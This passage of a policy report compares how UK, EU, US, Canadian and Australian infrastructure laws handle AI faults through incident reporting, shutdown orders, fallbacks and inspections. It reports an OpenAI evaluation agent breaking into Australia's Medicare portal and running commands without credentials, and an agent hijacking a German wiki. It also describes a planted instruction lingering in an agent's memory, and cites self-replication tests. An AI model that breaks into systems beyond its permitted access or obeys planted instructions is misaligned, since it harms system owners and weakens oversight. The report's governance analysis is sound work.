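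Deadlines that start when a company becomes aware of a failure also favour companies that monitor less closely. In the forecast case, a grid company that checks its errors weekly would discover the drift by about week 14 and might then have something to report. A company that never checks would become aware only when the power goes out. Regulators can offset this by treating weak monitoring as a breach of the security programme, but they would have to learn of it from something other than the company's failure reports.

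### The same fault at several companies

Some AI faults are reported, but it is hard to recognise when two reports describe the same fault. None of the regimes in the table expressly requires an operator to state whether an AI system was involved.

Under the draft CIRCIA regulations, a company's report of an AI failure could easily omit the model's version number, which is what another operator would most need. The company would describe the affected systems, the effects, the dates, the attacker's methods and its own defences. It would give product names and versions only for vulnerabilities that someone exploited, so this requirement would not apply if a model failed without anyone exploiting it.

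Mascellino describes a new voluntary reporting form that CISA released on 9 November. CISA asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat, and it uses MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' behaviour, for questions about what the company observed. A malfunctioning model fits none of the four types. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said reports are valuable because "one organization's detection is another's protection". His reasoning applies equally to reports of a faulty leak detector.

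An operator may mention the model in its own words. NIS2 requires the final report to cover the likely root cause, and the FCC also asks for causes. But one company will write "forecasting tool", another "vendor software" and a third "automated optimisation", so an official searching for AI faults will find only some of them.

This is easy to fix. A reporting form could include a yes-or-no question on whether an automated model or agent contributed to the incident, followed by fields for the supplier, product, version and, if the operator knows it, underlying model. The underlying model matters because two products with different names may depend on the same one. CISA might not even need to amend its draft rule, which already requires companies to provide any other information requested on the web form. The question would not help with faults outside the definition of a cyber incident, but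 it would help with the planted version of the agent case.

### When the developer and the operator learn at different times

A supplier that sees data from all its customers may notice a fault before any of them does. The maker of the leak detector, for example, might see alarms fall by a third across 40 pipelines in the week after its update. But if the maker collects no data and the first sign of the fault is spilled oil, its customers might find out first.

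The Medicare portal incident in Australia shows how long a developer's information can take to reach the affected organisation. The OpenAI agent broke into the public health insurance scheme's portal on 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Canberra). It was running in OpenAI's own evaluation rather than an operator's deployment, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how a utility's agent would behave, but stronger evidence about notification.

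Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health statistics agency, then turned to the portal, where it found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

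OpenAI noticed the intrusion 54 days later, on 11 August, during a review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. It emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public at 2:42 in the morning, and nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the prime minister criticised OpenAI's response.

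The government caused some of this delay, and the 54 days may reflect how hard it is to search billions of runs. The 29 days are harder to excuse, because by then OpenAI knew what had happened and the agency did not. Even if the portal had been a critical infrastructure asset, Australia's 12-hour reporting duty would have applied to the organisation responsible for it, which could hardly have reported the intrusion before first hearing of it 83 days after the event.

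Ampyx Cyber writes that OpenAI notified the New South Wales government on 1 October of a second June incident, which involved a web application with historical fire data. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not confirm that its agents had hijacked a German wiki until after Reuters published the story. According to Fortune, unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

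An operator's reporting duty can't solve this alone. The British Bill partly helps by requiring managed service providers to report their own incidents and warn customers who are likely to be affected. The draft CIRCIA regulations would also cover vendors of operational technology software, whatever their size, so the maker of the leak detector would probably have its own reporting duties, which most of the other regimes don't provide. But it would have to report only substantial cyber incidents that it experienced, and shipping a bad update is not one. A more useful duty would require a developer that discovers a dangerous fault in a model to warn the cyber agency and the operators using the model within a few days, and an email to a public inbox should not count as a warning.

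### PauseAI UK's proposals

PauseAI UK (2026), a group that campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, has made the most detailed proposal for changing the British reporting rules. In written evidence to the parliamentary committee on the Bill in January, it argued that regulators fail to recognise new types of failure because they classify incidents by their effects, and that the same model then fails in the same way elsewhere. It proposed a remedy with three parts.

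The first is a new factor in deciding whether an incident is significant, alongside the extent of disruption, the number of users affected, the duration and the area affected. The company would consider whether the incident involved a failure mode "not previously observed in the relevant sector" in an autonomous or adaptive machine-learning system. Near misses would count. PauseAI UK expects regulators to keep a shared register of known failure modes, and it wants companies to report when they are unsure whether a fault is new.

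Operators would also have to describe any such system associated with a reportable incident and explain its involvement. After receiving a report, the national cyber response team would have 72 hours to pass relevant technical information to the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Because the Bill requires operators to give first notice within 24 hours, the institute could hear about a fault within 96 hours of the operator learning of it. PauseAI UK points out that the Bill gives the institute no incident data, so the institute has to rely on public reports and whatever companies volunteer.

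Requiring details is the best of these ideas, and it directly addresses the gap in the forms. Sharing with the institute also makes sense, since a cyber response team may lack the expertise to tell why an agent went wrong.

The novelty factor has two more problems. As drafted, it is one factor among several, so a company could acknowledge that a fault was new and still decide that it was insignificant because it affected only 200 people. It also catches only the first case in a sector. Once the failure is on the register, the next seven companies to suffer it on a small scale would no longer meet the criterion, even though their reports would show that a shared model was to blame. A better test might be whether the fault, new or not, could recur at other operators.

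The criterion would also miss some of the test cases. The agent case would probably qualify if it was the first of its kind. The forecast case would not be new, because drift is among the best-known failures in machine learning. A forecasting model that only advises staff also may not be autonomous or adaptive. The leak detector does run by itself, but its failure would not be new either, because software updates have made products worse before.

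### Too many reports, and the same report twice

PauseAI UK describes the extra burden of sharing as minimal, a single additional element for the response team. That leaves out the work of operators, who would have to decide whether each odd output was a new failure mode, and of the people who would have to read the reports. If 500 companies each reported one doubtful case a week, the institute would receive 26,000 reports a year. It has just over 100 technical specialists, according to Narayan, so each would have about 260 reports to read on top of their existing work, which includes testing new models before release.

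Reporting rules should probably separate urgent reports from routine ones. A fault that could soon recur at another operator warrants notice within 24 hours, but most near misses do not. A grid company could log these near misses, with the product and version for each, and send the log to the regulator every three months. Analysts could then look for clusters, and operators would not have to write a formal report each time an engineer corrected a forecast.

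Companies will also be more candid if they don't expect a report to be used against them. American aviation has worked this way since the 1970s. Pilots report near misses to NASA, which does not regulate them, and the aviation regulator waives penalties for many unintentional violations that they report promptly. CIRCIA's protection is milder. Poireault notes that it would shield reports, but not the facts of the incident, from freedom of information requests and from use as evidence in enforcement. Some protection of this kind seems worth having for near misses, provided that a company can't use it to avoid fixing a fault.

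The other common objection, a reasonable one, is that operators must report the same incident more than once. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) observes that one cyber incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition of an incident. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the CIRCIA rule with existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

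The draft regulations would avoid duplicate reports mainly through agreements between CISA and other agencies. A company that had reported to another agency would not have to report again to CISA, as long as the two agencies collected substantially similar information on a similar timetable and had a way to share it. Adding questions about AI could complicate this. If CISA asked about models and the other agency did not, their forms would be less alike, and CISA might have to require a second report. CISA has discretion over what counts as similar, so it could overlook one extra question, but it would be better for all the agencies to adopt the same one.

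In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single reporting point, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA. A company would report an incident once, and the system would pass the information to the authorities responsible under NIS2, the data protection rules and several other laws. The original proposal did not include the AI Act among these laws, although the Act has its own requirement to report serious incidents.

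A single reporting point would cut paperwork, but it would not by itself make any more AI faults reportable. Reporting a near miss would remain voluntary under NIS2, and companies would still decide for themselves whether a drifting model had become a significant incident. But it would give the EU one place to add a question about AI. A regulator that wants the same question asked across the EU currently has to persuade the authorities of 27 countries.

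## Ordering an operator to change or stop an AI system

Once a regulator knows about an AI fault, it may need the operator to act before the operator's next security programme review. All five jurisdictions have some power to order this. Ministers hold the broadest powers, mostly for threats to national security, while a regulator can usually give orders only when an operator has neglected a duty.

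### Who can give an order

| Power | Who uses it | Ground | Speed and secrecy | Check on the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, cyber security direction (not in force) | Cabinet | Protecting a critical cyber system | No prior court approval; operator must keep it confidential | Judicial review afterwards |
| Canada, telecoms order | Cabinet or Minister of Industry | Securing the telecoms system | No prior court approval; may be secret | Judicial review afterwards |
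| UK, direction under the Bill | Secretary of State | A compromise, or the threat of one, that poses a national security risk | Consultation where practicable; may be secret | Judicial review |
| UK, NIS enforcement notice | Sector regulator | Breach of a duty | Operator can respond first | Appeal to a tribunal |
| EU, order under NIS2 | National authority | Breach of a duty, or the need to prevent or remedy an incident | Depends on national law | National courts |
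| Australia, ministerial direction | Home affairs minister | Risk to "security", backed by an adverse assessment from the domestic intelligence agency | Slow, because the minister must negotiate and consult first | Tribunal and courts |
| Australia, government assistance | Home affairs minister authorises, officials direct | Serious incident that no other regulatory system can deal with | Fast; each authorisation lasts up to 20 days | Limited judicial review |
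| Australia, repair of a risk programme | Home affairs department or regulator | "Serious deficiency" in the programme | Operator can respond first | Courts |
| US, TSA security directive | TSA administrator | Immediate need to protect transportation security | No public notice or comment; TSA can restrict the text | Oversight board must ratify within 90 days; federal appeals court |

Canada's Bill C-8 puts speed first. An earlier version required a judge to approve orders in advance, but that requirement was removed on procedural grounds. Mondaq's *Bill C-8 passes House of Commons following substantive amendments and Speaker's ruling* explains that, under the version sent to the Senate, courts review orders only after the government has made them. This is defensible for AI faults, because a hearing might have taken longer than the four-hour outage in the agent case. But a later court ruling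 does little for customers who lost service because a minister ordered the wrong system shut off.

British ministers would have more to consider before issuing a direction. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology expects a minister to ask whether there is any other way to deal with the threat. The minister might also weigh the cost of complying, conflicts with the company's other duties and any harmful consequences of the direction. Those consequences could easily be the most important consideration when the direction is to switch off AI.

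Both governments can forbid a company to reveal an order, which makes sense when disclosure might alert an attacker. If a model has drifted, there is no attacker to alert, and other operators using it would benefit from knowing. British ministers could permit disclosure, and it is hard to see why they would refuse for an ordinary malfunction. Under the Bill, a company also needs the minister's approval before it appoints a "skilled person" to help it comply, and the minister may consult a list published by GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. This could cause trouble with a tool such as a leak detector, because the people who understand it best probably work for the firm that makes it.

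### Whether an AI fault is a sufficient ground

Among the powers already in force, Canada's telecoms power is the clearest fit for an AI fault. The Government of Canada summarises it as a power to direct companies to do, or refrain from doing, anything "necessary to secure the Canadian telecommunications system". The clause reproduced by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2025) introduces its list of threats with "including", so threats not on the list can also count. In the agent case, the minister could order the operator to withdraw the agent's credentials without first establishing whether there had been an attack.

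The cabinet's power over other operators, once in force, also does not expressly require an attacker, since its purpose is to protect critical cyber systems. But a cabinet is unlikely to intervene over one grid company's demand forecast. Compliance orders, which Osler's *Canada's Bill C-8* lists among the Act's other enforcement tools, look more practical. A regulator could order a pipeline company to manage third-party risks to the standard the Act requires.

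The British Bill refers to a "security or operational compromise", and "operational" seems broad enough to cover a malfunction. The requirement of a risk to national security is harder to meet. A single pipeline leak would not pose such a risk. The agent case might, if 2 million people could not call an ambulance, and a faulty model shared by most of the country's grid companies very probably would. The department's example is a foreign state hiding in an operator's network, but the ground as drafted depends on how serious the danger is, not on who caused it.

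British regulators can use ordinary enforcement notices for smaller faults. Ofcom can also act faster than most, because it can direct a telecoms company to take interim steps before Ofcom has finished investigating. It needs reasonable grounds to think that the company is breaching its security duties, and a security compromise must be happening or imminent. An outage counts as a compromise, so Ofcom could use this power when a faulty AI agent causes or is about to cause one.

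Australia's three powers apply differently to AI faults. The ministerial direction depends on "security" as defined in the intelligence agencies' legislation, which covers espionage, sabotage, foreign interference and similar threats. An AI fault without an attacker would not meet that test. The assistance powers used to require a cyber security incident, but in late 2024 Parliament widened them so that the minister can authorise directions over other serious incidents too. An AI fault could now qualify for these directions if it seriously threatened social or economic stability. The agent case might reach that level, but the leak and forecast cases almost certainly would not. Direct intervention by the Australian Signals Directorate still requires a cyber incident.

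The Australian power to order an operator to repair its risk programme came from the same reform. It doesn't require an incident, so it suits model drift, which officials would ideally address before it causes one. But the power covers only "serious" deficiencies, meaning those that pose a material risk to national security, defence, or social or economic stability. A grid company that never checks its forecasts against demand may have a poor programme without meeting that test.

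TSA would have to show that a pipeline fault threatens transportation *security*. A supplier's botched update is not obviously a security matter, although the agency could argue that a pipeline without working leak detection is an easier target. In the forecast case, the US Department of Energy has a separate emergency power to order power stations to run during a shortage, whatever the cause. That could maintain the electricity supply without changing the model.

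Regulators in Canada, Britain and the EU will therefore mostly have to show that the company neglected a duty, which is a problem when the company has been careful. Suppose the pipeline company tested its detector, negotiated a notice period for updates and kept good records, but the supplier broke the contract by installing a new version overnight. The detector now misses as much as it would at a careless company, but the regulator has a weaker basis for an order. NIS2 comes closest to solving this, because it lets authorities issue binding instructions to prevent or remedy an incident as well as to correct a breach of duty.

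### How TSA rewrote its pipeline directives

An official with a valid ground for an order still has to decide how detailed to make it. TSA struggled with this after the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021. Its first directive, issued later that month, was fairly simple. It required critical pipeline companies to report cyber incidents, name a coordinator available at all hours, and compare their practices with TSA's existing voluntary guidelines.

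The second directive, in July 2021, was much more detailed. It required technical measures against ransomware and set deadlines for steps such as changing passwords and installing patches. TSA kept most of the text from the public. Operators objected that TSA was applying rules written for office computers to pipelines. A company can restart an office laptop at lunchtime, but it may have to wait for a planned shutdown to patch a controller that runs a pump. Companies could ask TSA to approve alternative measures, and many did, so the agency had to consider exceptions one at a time.

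In July 2022 TSA replaced the detailed measures with required outcomes. A company had to separate its office and operational networks so that the pipeline could keep running safely if either was compromised. It also had to control access, monitor continuously for threats, and patch according to risk. Each company proposed how it would achieve these outcomes in an implementation plan, which it had to follow once TSA approved it. The 2023 version added a requirement to test the measures on a regular schedule.

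In November 2024, TSA proposed a rule that would make this approach permanent and extend it to railways and some other surface transport. Comments closed in February 2025, and TSA had not finalised the rule by the end of that year. Five years after an emergency that lasted less than a week, pipeline companies were still working under renewed directives.

An order about AI could easily repeat the mistake of July 2021. Requiring a company to retrain every model every 90 days, for example, could make a good leak detector worse if the last 90 days included no leaks. It would be more useful to require an outcome, such as detecting a leak of 2% of the flow within 30 minutes, and let the company choose how to meet it, whether with the AI model, older software or both. In the first hours of a failure, though, a specific order is better. If an AI agent is disconnecting subscribers, the operator should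 revoke its credentials before anyone drafts an implementation plan.

### An order against one supplier's technology

The UK's direction on Huawei is an example of a government objecting to a supplier rather than to an operator's behaviour. In July 2020, after American sanctions made Huawei's chip supply less reliable, ministers announced that the company's equipment would have to leave Britain's 5G networks. They then needed a statute to enforce the decision, and in October 2022 the government used the Telecommunications Security Act to issue a legally binding direction to 35 telecoms companies.

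The companies had to stop installing new Huawei equipment in 5G networks immediately. They had until the end of 2023 to remove it from the network core, which handles the most sensitive functions, and have until the end of 2027 to remove it from the rest of 5G. Ministers extended the core deadline by eleven months from the date they first proposed because rushing the work could have caused outages. The process will have taken about seven and a half years from announcement to final removal.

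An operator can disconnect an AI model much faster than it can replace thousands of masts. But the old masts carried calls until the new ones were ready, whereas a hosted model stops working as soon as the operator disconnects it or the supplier withdraws it. The government could set removal dates for an AI product in the same way, first banning new installations and then giving operators time to replace the ones in use. A phased removal would suit a product that still works but whose supplier ministers distrust, but not a detector that is already missing leaks.

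The Huawei power also needs a national security reason and applies only to telecoms. In August, *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the government wanted something similar for energy, water, transport and healthcare, including a possible ban on buying from risky vendors. The stated concern was vendors connected to hostile states, which would not include a small British firm that released a bad update, even if many pipelines used its detector.

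In September, Howse reported that ministers were considering whether to limit access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. Using such a power against a widely adopted model could harm the operators it was meant to protect. If a dozen utilities had built their control-room assistants on the model, all of them would lose those assistants at once, and the government might not know which ones were affected. With an inventory like New York's, officials would at least know which utilities to contact first.

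### Off, back or watched in the leak case

If the regulator learns about the leak detector while the faulty version is still running, it could order the company to switch the detector off, return to the earlier version, or keep the new version on while staff monitor the line by other means.

Invented figures help to compare these. The pipeline carries 1,000 cubic metres of oil an hour, and a 2% leak releases 20 cubic metres an hour. The earlier version would have raised an alarm in 15 minutes. Staff can also compare the volumes entering and leaving the line every hour, but they need two readings to be confident of a leak this small.

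| Order | How the company finds the next leak of this size | Time | Oil released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off, with nothing in its place | By chance, as before | 6 hours | 120 cubic metres |
| Switch off, with hourly comparisons | Staff comparing volumes | 2 hours | 40 cubic metres |
| Leave on, with hourly comparisons | Staff, or the detector if it works | At most 2 hours | At most 40 cubic metres |
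| Return to the earlier version | The earlier version's alarm | 15 minutes | 5 cubic metres |

Switching the detector off does little to improve safety. The new version is less sensitive, but it may still catch a large rupture, and it can't open a valve or move oil. The main danger is that staff will take the absence of an alarm to mean that nothing is wrong. If they are told not to assume this and to check for themselves, leaving the detector on is at least as safe as turning it off, unless false alarms keep distracting them.

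Returning to the earlier version is the best choice if the company can get it. A supplier that hosts the software may have deleted it or may refuse to run two versions at once. The update may also have fixed a security weakness that going back would reopen. A sensible order would therefore require hourly comparisons immediately and the earlier version within, say, 24 hours, provided that it still detects recorded leaks. If neither is possible, the regulator may have to consider ordering the company to reduce the flow or stop the pipeline. Stopping a pipeline can cause serious disruption; Colonial's shutdown, for example, led to fuel shortages across the south-eastern United States.

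The legal basis for such an order varies by country. An EU authority could issue it as an instruction to remedy an incident, if it accepts that the detector has lost its integrity. The British regulator would need a breach of the security duty, and a Canadian regulator with the Act in force would probably look for one in how the company managed its supplier. The Australian and TSA powers would be hard to apply to a single leak. In several of these countries, pipeline safety law is probably the more natural source of an order, since it exists to prevent oil spills.

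If a ministerial direction under the British Bill conflicts with another regulatory duty and the minister notifies the company, the other duty would stop applying while the direction lasts. A company told to switch off its only leak detector could therefore be excused from a rule requiring leak detection. The company would avoid a penalty, but the soil next to the pipe would still be unprotected from leaks.

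The agent case is easier. An agent can do more harm every minute it has live credentials, so the operator should revoke them before investigating. Engineers can make routing changes by hand if enough of them still know how. In the forecast case, staff can estimate demand from similar recent days, which is less accurate than using a good model but better than using one whose forecasts are 1,200 megawatts too low.

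### PauseAI UK on shutdown and fallback

In its evidence on the British Bill, PauseAI UK argued that a power to order a shutdown is of little use unless someone has prepared for one. It pointed out that the Bill does not require operators to be technically able to disable an AI system or to keep a basic service going afterwards. It compared the Bill's power to permission to press a button that might not exist or work. PauseAI UK called this lack of preparation the most important weakness for the committee to examine.

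The second gap affects the operator's incentives. Without a fallback, an engineer who sees a network agent behaving strangely will be tempted to leave it running, because turning it off would certainly cause an outage, while leaving it on might not cause a disaster. A minister would be reluctant to issue the direction for the same reason. The company could also face a fine for failing to do something it was never equipped to do. The Bill as introduced allows penalties of up to £100,000 a day for continuing to breach a direction.

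PauseAI UK proposed making regulations compulsory on this point. Operators would have to identify their essential functions and be able to run them in a "degraded mode" without any autonomous or adaptive machine-learning system. They would also have to be able to disable or isolate such a system, either on their own judgment or when the regulator directs it for reasons of security or safety. They would have to test both abilities periodically and send the regulator the results. The reference to safety is valuable because it would avoid the national security test. But the draft only requires operators to be *capable* of obeying a regulator's direction, so Parliament would still need to ensure that the regulator has the power to give one.

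Some of the supporting evidence is less relevant to infrastructure. PauseAI UK cites the AI Security Institute's finding that models' success in self-replication tests rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025, and warns that a system able to copy itself may have no single off switch. This is a serious concern about advanced agents with broad access to computers, but a demand forecasting tool won't copy itself, and an operator can stop using it by ignoring its forecasts. The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which PauseAI UK notes had nothing to do with AI, is closer to the everyday problem because companies with no other way of working stopped when their computers did.

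PauseAI UK also overstates its complaint that ministers would be too slow. It correctly notes that the express exemption from consultation covers national security and not urgency, but the Bill requires consultation only so far as it is reasonably practicable. A minister with 20 minutes to act could fairly decide that consulting was not practicable. The better objection is that no minister can act as fast as an AI agent. Whatever the consultation rules, the operator needs its own way to stop the agent, and ideally an automatic limit that takes effect before anyone notices a problem.

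### What a fallback costs

Operators buy AI partly to save money, and a rule that makes them keep the old system too could cancel the saving. The pipeline company would pay for two kinds of leak detection. A telecoms company would need engineers who practise rerouting traffic by hand often enough to stay good at it, even though the agent does the work almost every day. Large companies can spread that cost over millions of customers, but small ones can't, and some might keep older, less accurate tools instead of buying AI.

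Whether a fallback is worth the expense depends on what it prevents. A fallback that costs £300,000 a year pays for itself if it prevents a £15 million failure more than once in 50 years. A fallback for a telecoms agent that can cut off 2 million people seems to pass this test easily. A fallback for software that recommends when to repaint a substation would be a waste, since the company could do without the advice for a month. Nobody has good failure rates for the cases in between, partly because there are many failures that operators don't have to report.

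The cost also depends heavily on the type of fallback. Comparing volumes every hour may need only the company's existing flow meters and a few minutes of someone's time. Keeping the previous version of a model for 90 days may require little more than storage and a line in the contract. Running a complete second system around the clock is much more expensive, but PauseAI UK's draft doesn't require one, because it allows a degraded mode to be slower and less efficient than normal service. But the draft covers every autonomous or adaptive system at every operator of an essential service. A rule based on how much harm the system could do would be easier to defend.

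As a milder alternative, PauseAI UK proposed to the committee that the government publish guidance on shutdown and continuity within 12 months of the law taking effect, and be required to make regulations if the guidance proved insufficient. For most systems that is probably the better start, because nobody yet knows what a reasonable degraded mode looks like for each industry. But there is little reason to wait a year before requiring operators to test whether they can revoke the credentials of agents that can change a live network, since they can run that test in an afternoon.

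## Inspecting AI systems and investigating their failures

An order to fix an AI system does little good unless someone can check that the operator obeyed it and that the fix worked. All five jurisdictions let officials demand documents, and most let them enter premises and question staff. But legislators meant these powers mainly for checking security controls. An inspector could use all of them on a grid company's forecasting model and still not find out whether its forecasts are accurate.

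### What a NERC CIP audit examines

The American grid audits are among the most detailed inspections under these laws. Six regional organisations carry out most of them on NERC's behalf. At least once every three years, they audit the companies that run the high-voltage grid in real time. They audit other companies according to risk. The audit team usually gives about 90 days' notice. It first asks for lists of control centres and substations, the computers in each BES Cyber System, the people with access and the changes the company has made. It then picks a sample from each list and asks for detailed evidence.

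If the sample includes a server in a control centre, the auditors would ask what software is on it and who authorised each change. They would compare the open network ports with the ones the company says it needs, and check that staff assessed new security patches within 35 days. They would also want proof that the server logs successful and failed log-ins, and that the company keeps those logs for at least 90 days. On site, they might look at the door records and ask an engineer to show them how she approves a change, because staff may not follow the written procedure.

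None of these checks would compare forecasts with actual demand, so a forecasting model on that server could pass them all even if it had drifted. Similarly, an audit of a network agent's account could confirm that a manager signed the correct form to grant its permissions, even if granting them was clearly unreasonable.

The auditors are not at fault, because they check companies against the text of a standard, and no cybersecurity requirement covers inaccurate forecasts.

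Inspectors under some other regimes have more freedom. Under Britain's NIS Regulations, an inspector can enter an operator's premises at a reasonable time, copy documents, take statements, and carry out tests or tell the operator to do so. Ofcom can require a telecoms company to test its network and make staff available for interview. NIS2 lets national authorities carry out on-site inspections, targeted audits and security scans. They can do this at any time for "essential" entities, which are mostly large companies in the most critical sectors, but they generally need some sign that the rules have been broken before they inspect other covered entities.

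Once Canada's Act is in force, regulators can use an operator's computers to examine the information on them, and can order the operator to audit itself. Australian officials can demand information, enter premises with consent or a warrant, and require a vulnerability assessment of a system of national significance. TSA requires pipeline companies to assess at least a third of their security measures each year, and all of them within three years.

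The British power to test is probably the most useful of these for AI. It covers more than simulated hacking, so an inspector could ask a pipeline company to run its leak detector on recordings of old leaks. The company might object that the detector's accuracy has nothing to do with security, which would repeat the dispute over the definition of an incident.

### What an AI inspection would need

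To check whether a model behaves well, an inspector has to be able to test it, using a copy of the model or a connection to it that is kept apart from the live equipment. Testing a leak detector requires recordings of flow and pressure, while testing an agent requires a simulated network where it can do no damage. The inspector should choose at least some of the test cases, because a supplier that chooses them all will pick ones it knows the model can handle.

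The inspector also needs to know which version of the model was running, and when. If the company runs the model on its own servers, it can calculate a hash, a short string of characters derived from the model's files. If anyone alters even one of the model's learned values, the hash changes. A daily record of hashes would show which night the supplier in the leak case replaced the detector, even if the product's version number stayed the same.

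An operator using a hosted model has no files to hash, so it has to trust the supplier about which model is running. Narayan told Parliament in October that the government would explore how British hardware expertise could help outsiders verify important claims about how AI systems are developed and operated. That work has barely begun, but a chip that could prove which model it had run would be very useful to an infrastructure inspector.

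Records of what the model received and did are harder to specify, especially for agents. *FAIR-A4*, a paper on the governance of AI agents, sets out the problem as a formula:

αₜ = π(mₜ, oₜ, T, P)

Here αₜ is the agent's action at time t. The model, π, produces this action from the agent's memory (mₜ) and observations (oₜ) at that time, the agent's available tools (T) and the policy that governs the agent (P). The paper argues that existing governance does document the policy, and sometimes the model, but gives little visibility into how the memory changes, how the agent uses its tools, or how anyone could trace an action to its origins.

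In the agent case, an ordinary security log would supply αₜ (the route change) and the name of the account that made it. The telecoms company could work out T from the agent's permissions and probably has a copy of P. It may not have kept the fault ticket the agent was reading, which is part of oₜ. Memory is the easiest part to overlook. If the agent read a planted instruction on Friday and saved a note to itself, every ticket it read on Monday could be harmless, and an inspector who had only Monday's tickets would wrongly conclude that there had been no attacker.

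Even with complete records, a single rerun may prove little, because language models usually generate text partly at random. The inspector would need to repeat the situation many times. If the agent withdraws the routes in 70 of 100 simulated runs with the suspicious ticket and in 2 of 100 without it, the ticket was very likely the cause. This test only works if the inspector has the same model with the same settings, and a supplier may have replaced that model weeks before the inspection.

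Some agents also delegate work. On 1 May 2026 the cyber authorities of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States published joint guidance on adopting agents. Hunton's *Cybersecurity Authorities Issue Joint Guidance on the Adoption of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes that such systems may create sub-agents for specific tasks. If all the sub-agents share one account, the log will record that "the agent" changed the routes, but not which sub-agent did so or what its task was.

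Much of an investigation depends on the supplier, because the operator can hand over its own logs but can't produce an old version of a hosted model or explain what changed between two versions. A contract could require the supplier to keep each version for a year and to answer a regulator's questions. Suppliers will worry about trade secrets, sometimes with good reason, but an inspector in the leak case would not need to see the inside of the detector. The inspector could show that the update had made the product worse by running the old and new versions on the same 30 recordings and counting the alarms.

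### Investigating the forecast error

The forecast case needs less technology than the agent case. Suppose an inspector visits the grid company in the week after the power cut, which came in week 40 of the drift. She asks for four columns of daily data for the past year: the forecast, the actual demand, the weather data the model received and the model version in use.

Whether she reads the first two columns for a single day or over several weeks can greatly affect what she concludes. By week 20, on the figures used earlier, the forecasts were 500 megawatts too low on average, with daily variation of about 300 megawatts. If she checked one day from that week, there is about a 63% chance that the shortfall would be under 600 megawatts, which is within two standard deviations of normal for this model. She might well conclude that the model was working normally. If she averaged the four weeks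 up to then, the shortfall would be about 460 megawatts, roughly eight times the standard error of 57. Real errors tend to be correlated from one day to the next, so the true contrast is smaller, but the drift would still be hard to miss.

The inspector also needs records that go back far enough. If the company kept forecasts for only 90 days, the minimum that NERC sets for security logs, its data would begin around week 27, when the average shortfall was already about 675 megawatts. She could see that the forecasts were bad and getting worse, but not that a simple weekly check would have revealed the problem in week 14. That missing evidence matters if the regulator later has to show that the company neglected its duty and wasn't just unlucky.

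Next she has to separate drift from other causes. The most direct way is to rerun the forecast for the day of the power cut under different conditions.

| What the inspector runs | Result to look for | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The same model with the same inputs | A different forecast from the one staff received | Someone changed the model or the figure, or the records are wrong |
| The same model with corrected weather data | A much better forecast | Bad input data, such as a stuck temperature feed |
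| The previous version with the same inputs | A much better forecast | A faulty update |
| A version retrained on more recent demand | A much better forecast | Drift |

In the forecast case, only the last of these would help. Retraining would remove most of the 1,000 megawatts that came from drift, but leave the 200 megawatts of ordinary daily variation. The inspector would have to exclude data from the day of the power cut onward, because otherwise the new model would be trained on information that wasn't available when the original forecast was made.

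The reruns would not explain why the staff trusted the forecast. To find out, she would have to ask who looked at past errors, whether anyone had raised a concern, and whether the shift engineer had authority to schedule more generation than the model's output indicated. If an engineer noticed the shortfall in June and was told to stop worrying, that is evidence of a different failing than if the engineer never saw the figures.

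Most of this work can be done with a spreadsheet by someone who knows which columns to request. The legal basis is weaker than the method. A CIP audit would probably exclude the model because of the 15-minute rule. A British inspector could try this today, and would have a firmer legal basis once the Bill adds "operation" to the definition of an incident.

### Whether regulators have the people

Few regulators publish how many of their inspectors understand machine learning, and the evidence on cybersecurity staffing is discouraging. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found in 2018 that staffing in TSA's pipeline security branch had ranged from 1 to 14 people since 2010. It also found that TSA had no workforce plan identifying the cybersecurity skills it needed. TSA hired more people after the Colonial attack. In Britain, the National Audit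 Office reported in January 2025 that one in three cybersecurity posts in central government had been vacant or filled by temporary staff in 2023–24. Most of those posts were outside regulators, but regulators recruit from the same small group of specialists, often competing with operators and suppliers that pay more.

In February 2024 the British government announced £10 million to help regulators develop AI skills and tools. A few months later, a Commons committee said this was not enough. The money was for regulators across the economy, so the twelve that oversee the NIS Regulations could expect only part of it.

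UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a proposal from some peers for a single cyber regulator, with a report on its staffing and technical expertise. One regulator could share scarce AI specialists among industries. But it might lose people who know how a control room works, who are as necessary to the forecast investigation as data scientists. A team of AI inspectors shared by all twelve regulators would avoid much of that loss.

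Such a team need not be very large. If 500 operators were each inspected once every three years, and each inspection took two AI specialists three weeks, there would be about 167 inspections a year, requiring 1,000 weeks of work. At 44 working weeks per person, that would occupy about 23 people. Borrowing them from the AI Security Institute would take more than a fifth of its technical specialists away from testing frontier models. Its specialists would also be better suited to inspecting an agent built on a language model than a model trained on one region's electricity demand.

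The law firm Pinsent Masons published a warning that Prime Minister Andy Burnham's reorganisation of the departments responsible for AI and the digital economy raised questions about continuity in the team handling the Bill. Implementing the Bill was already going to take until 2029. That gives regulators time to recruit, if someone funds it, but operators are unlikely to wait that long before giving AI agents more to do.

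### How AI agents got into the British Bill

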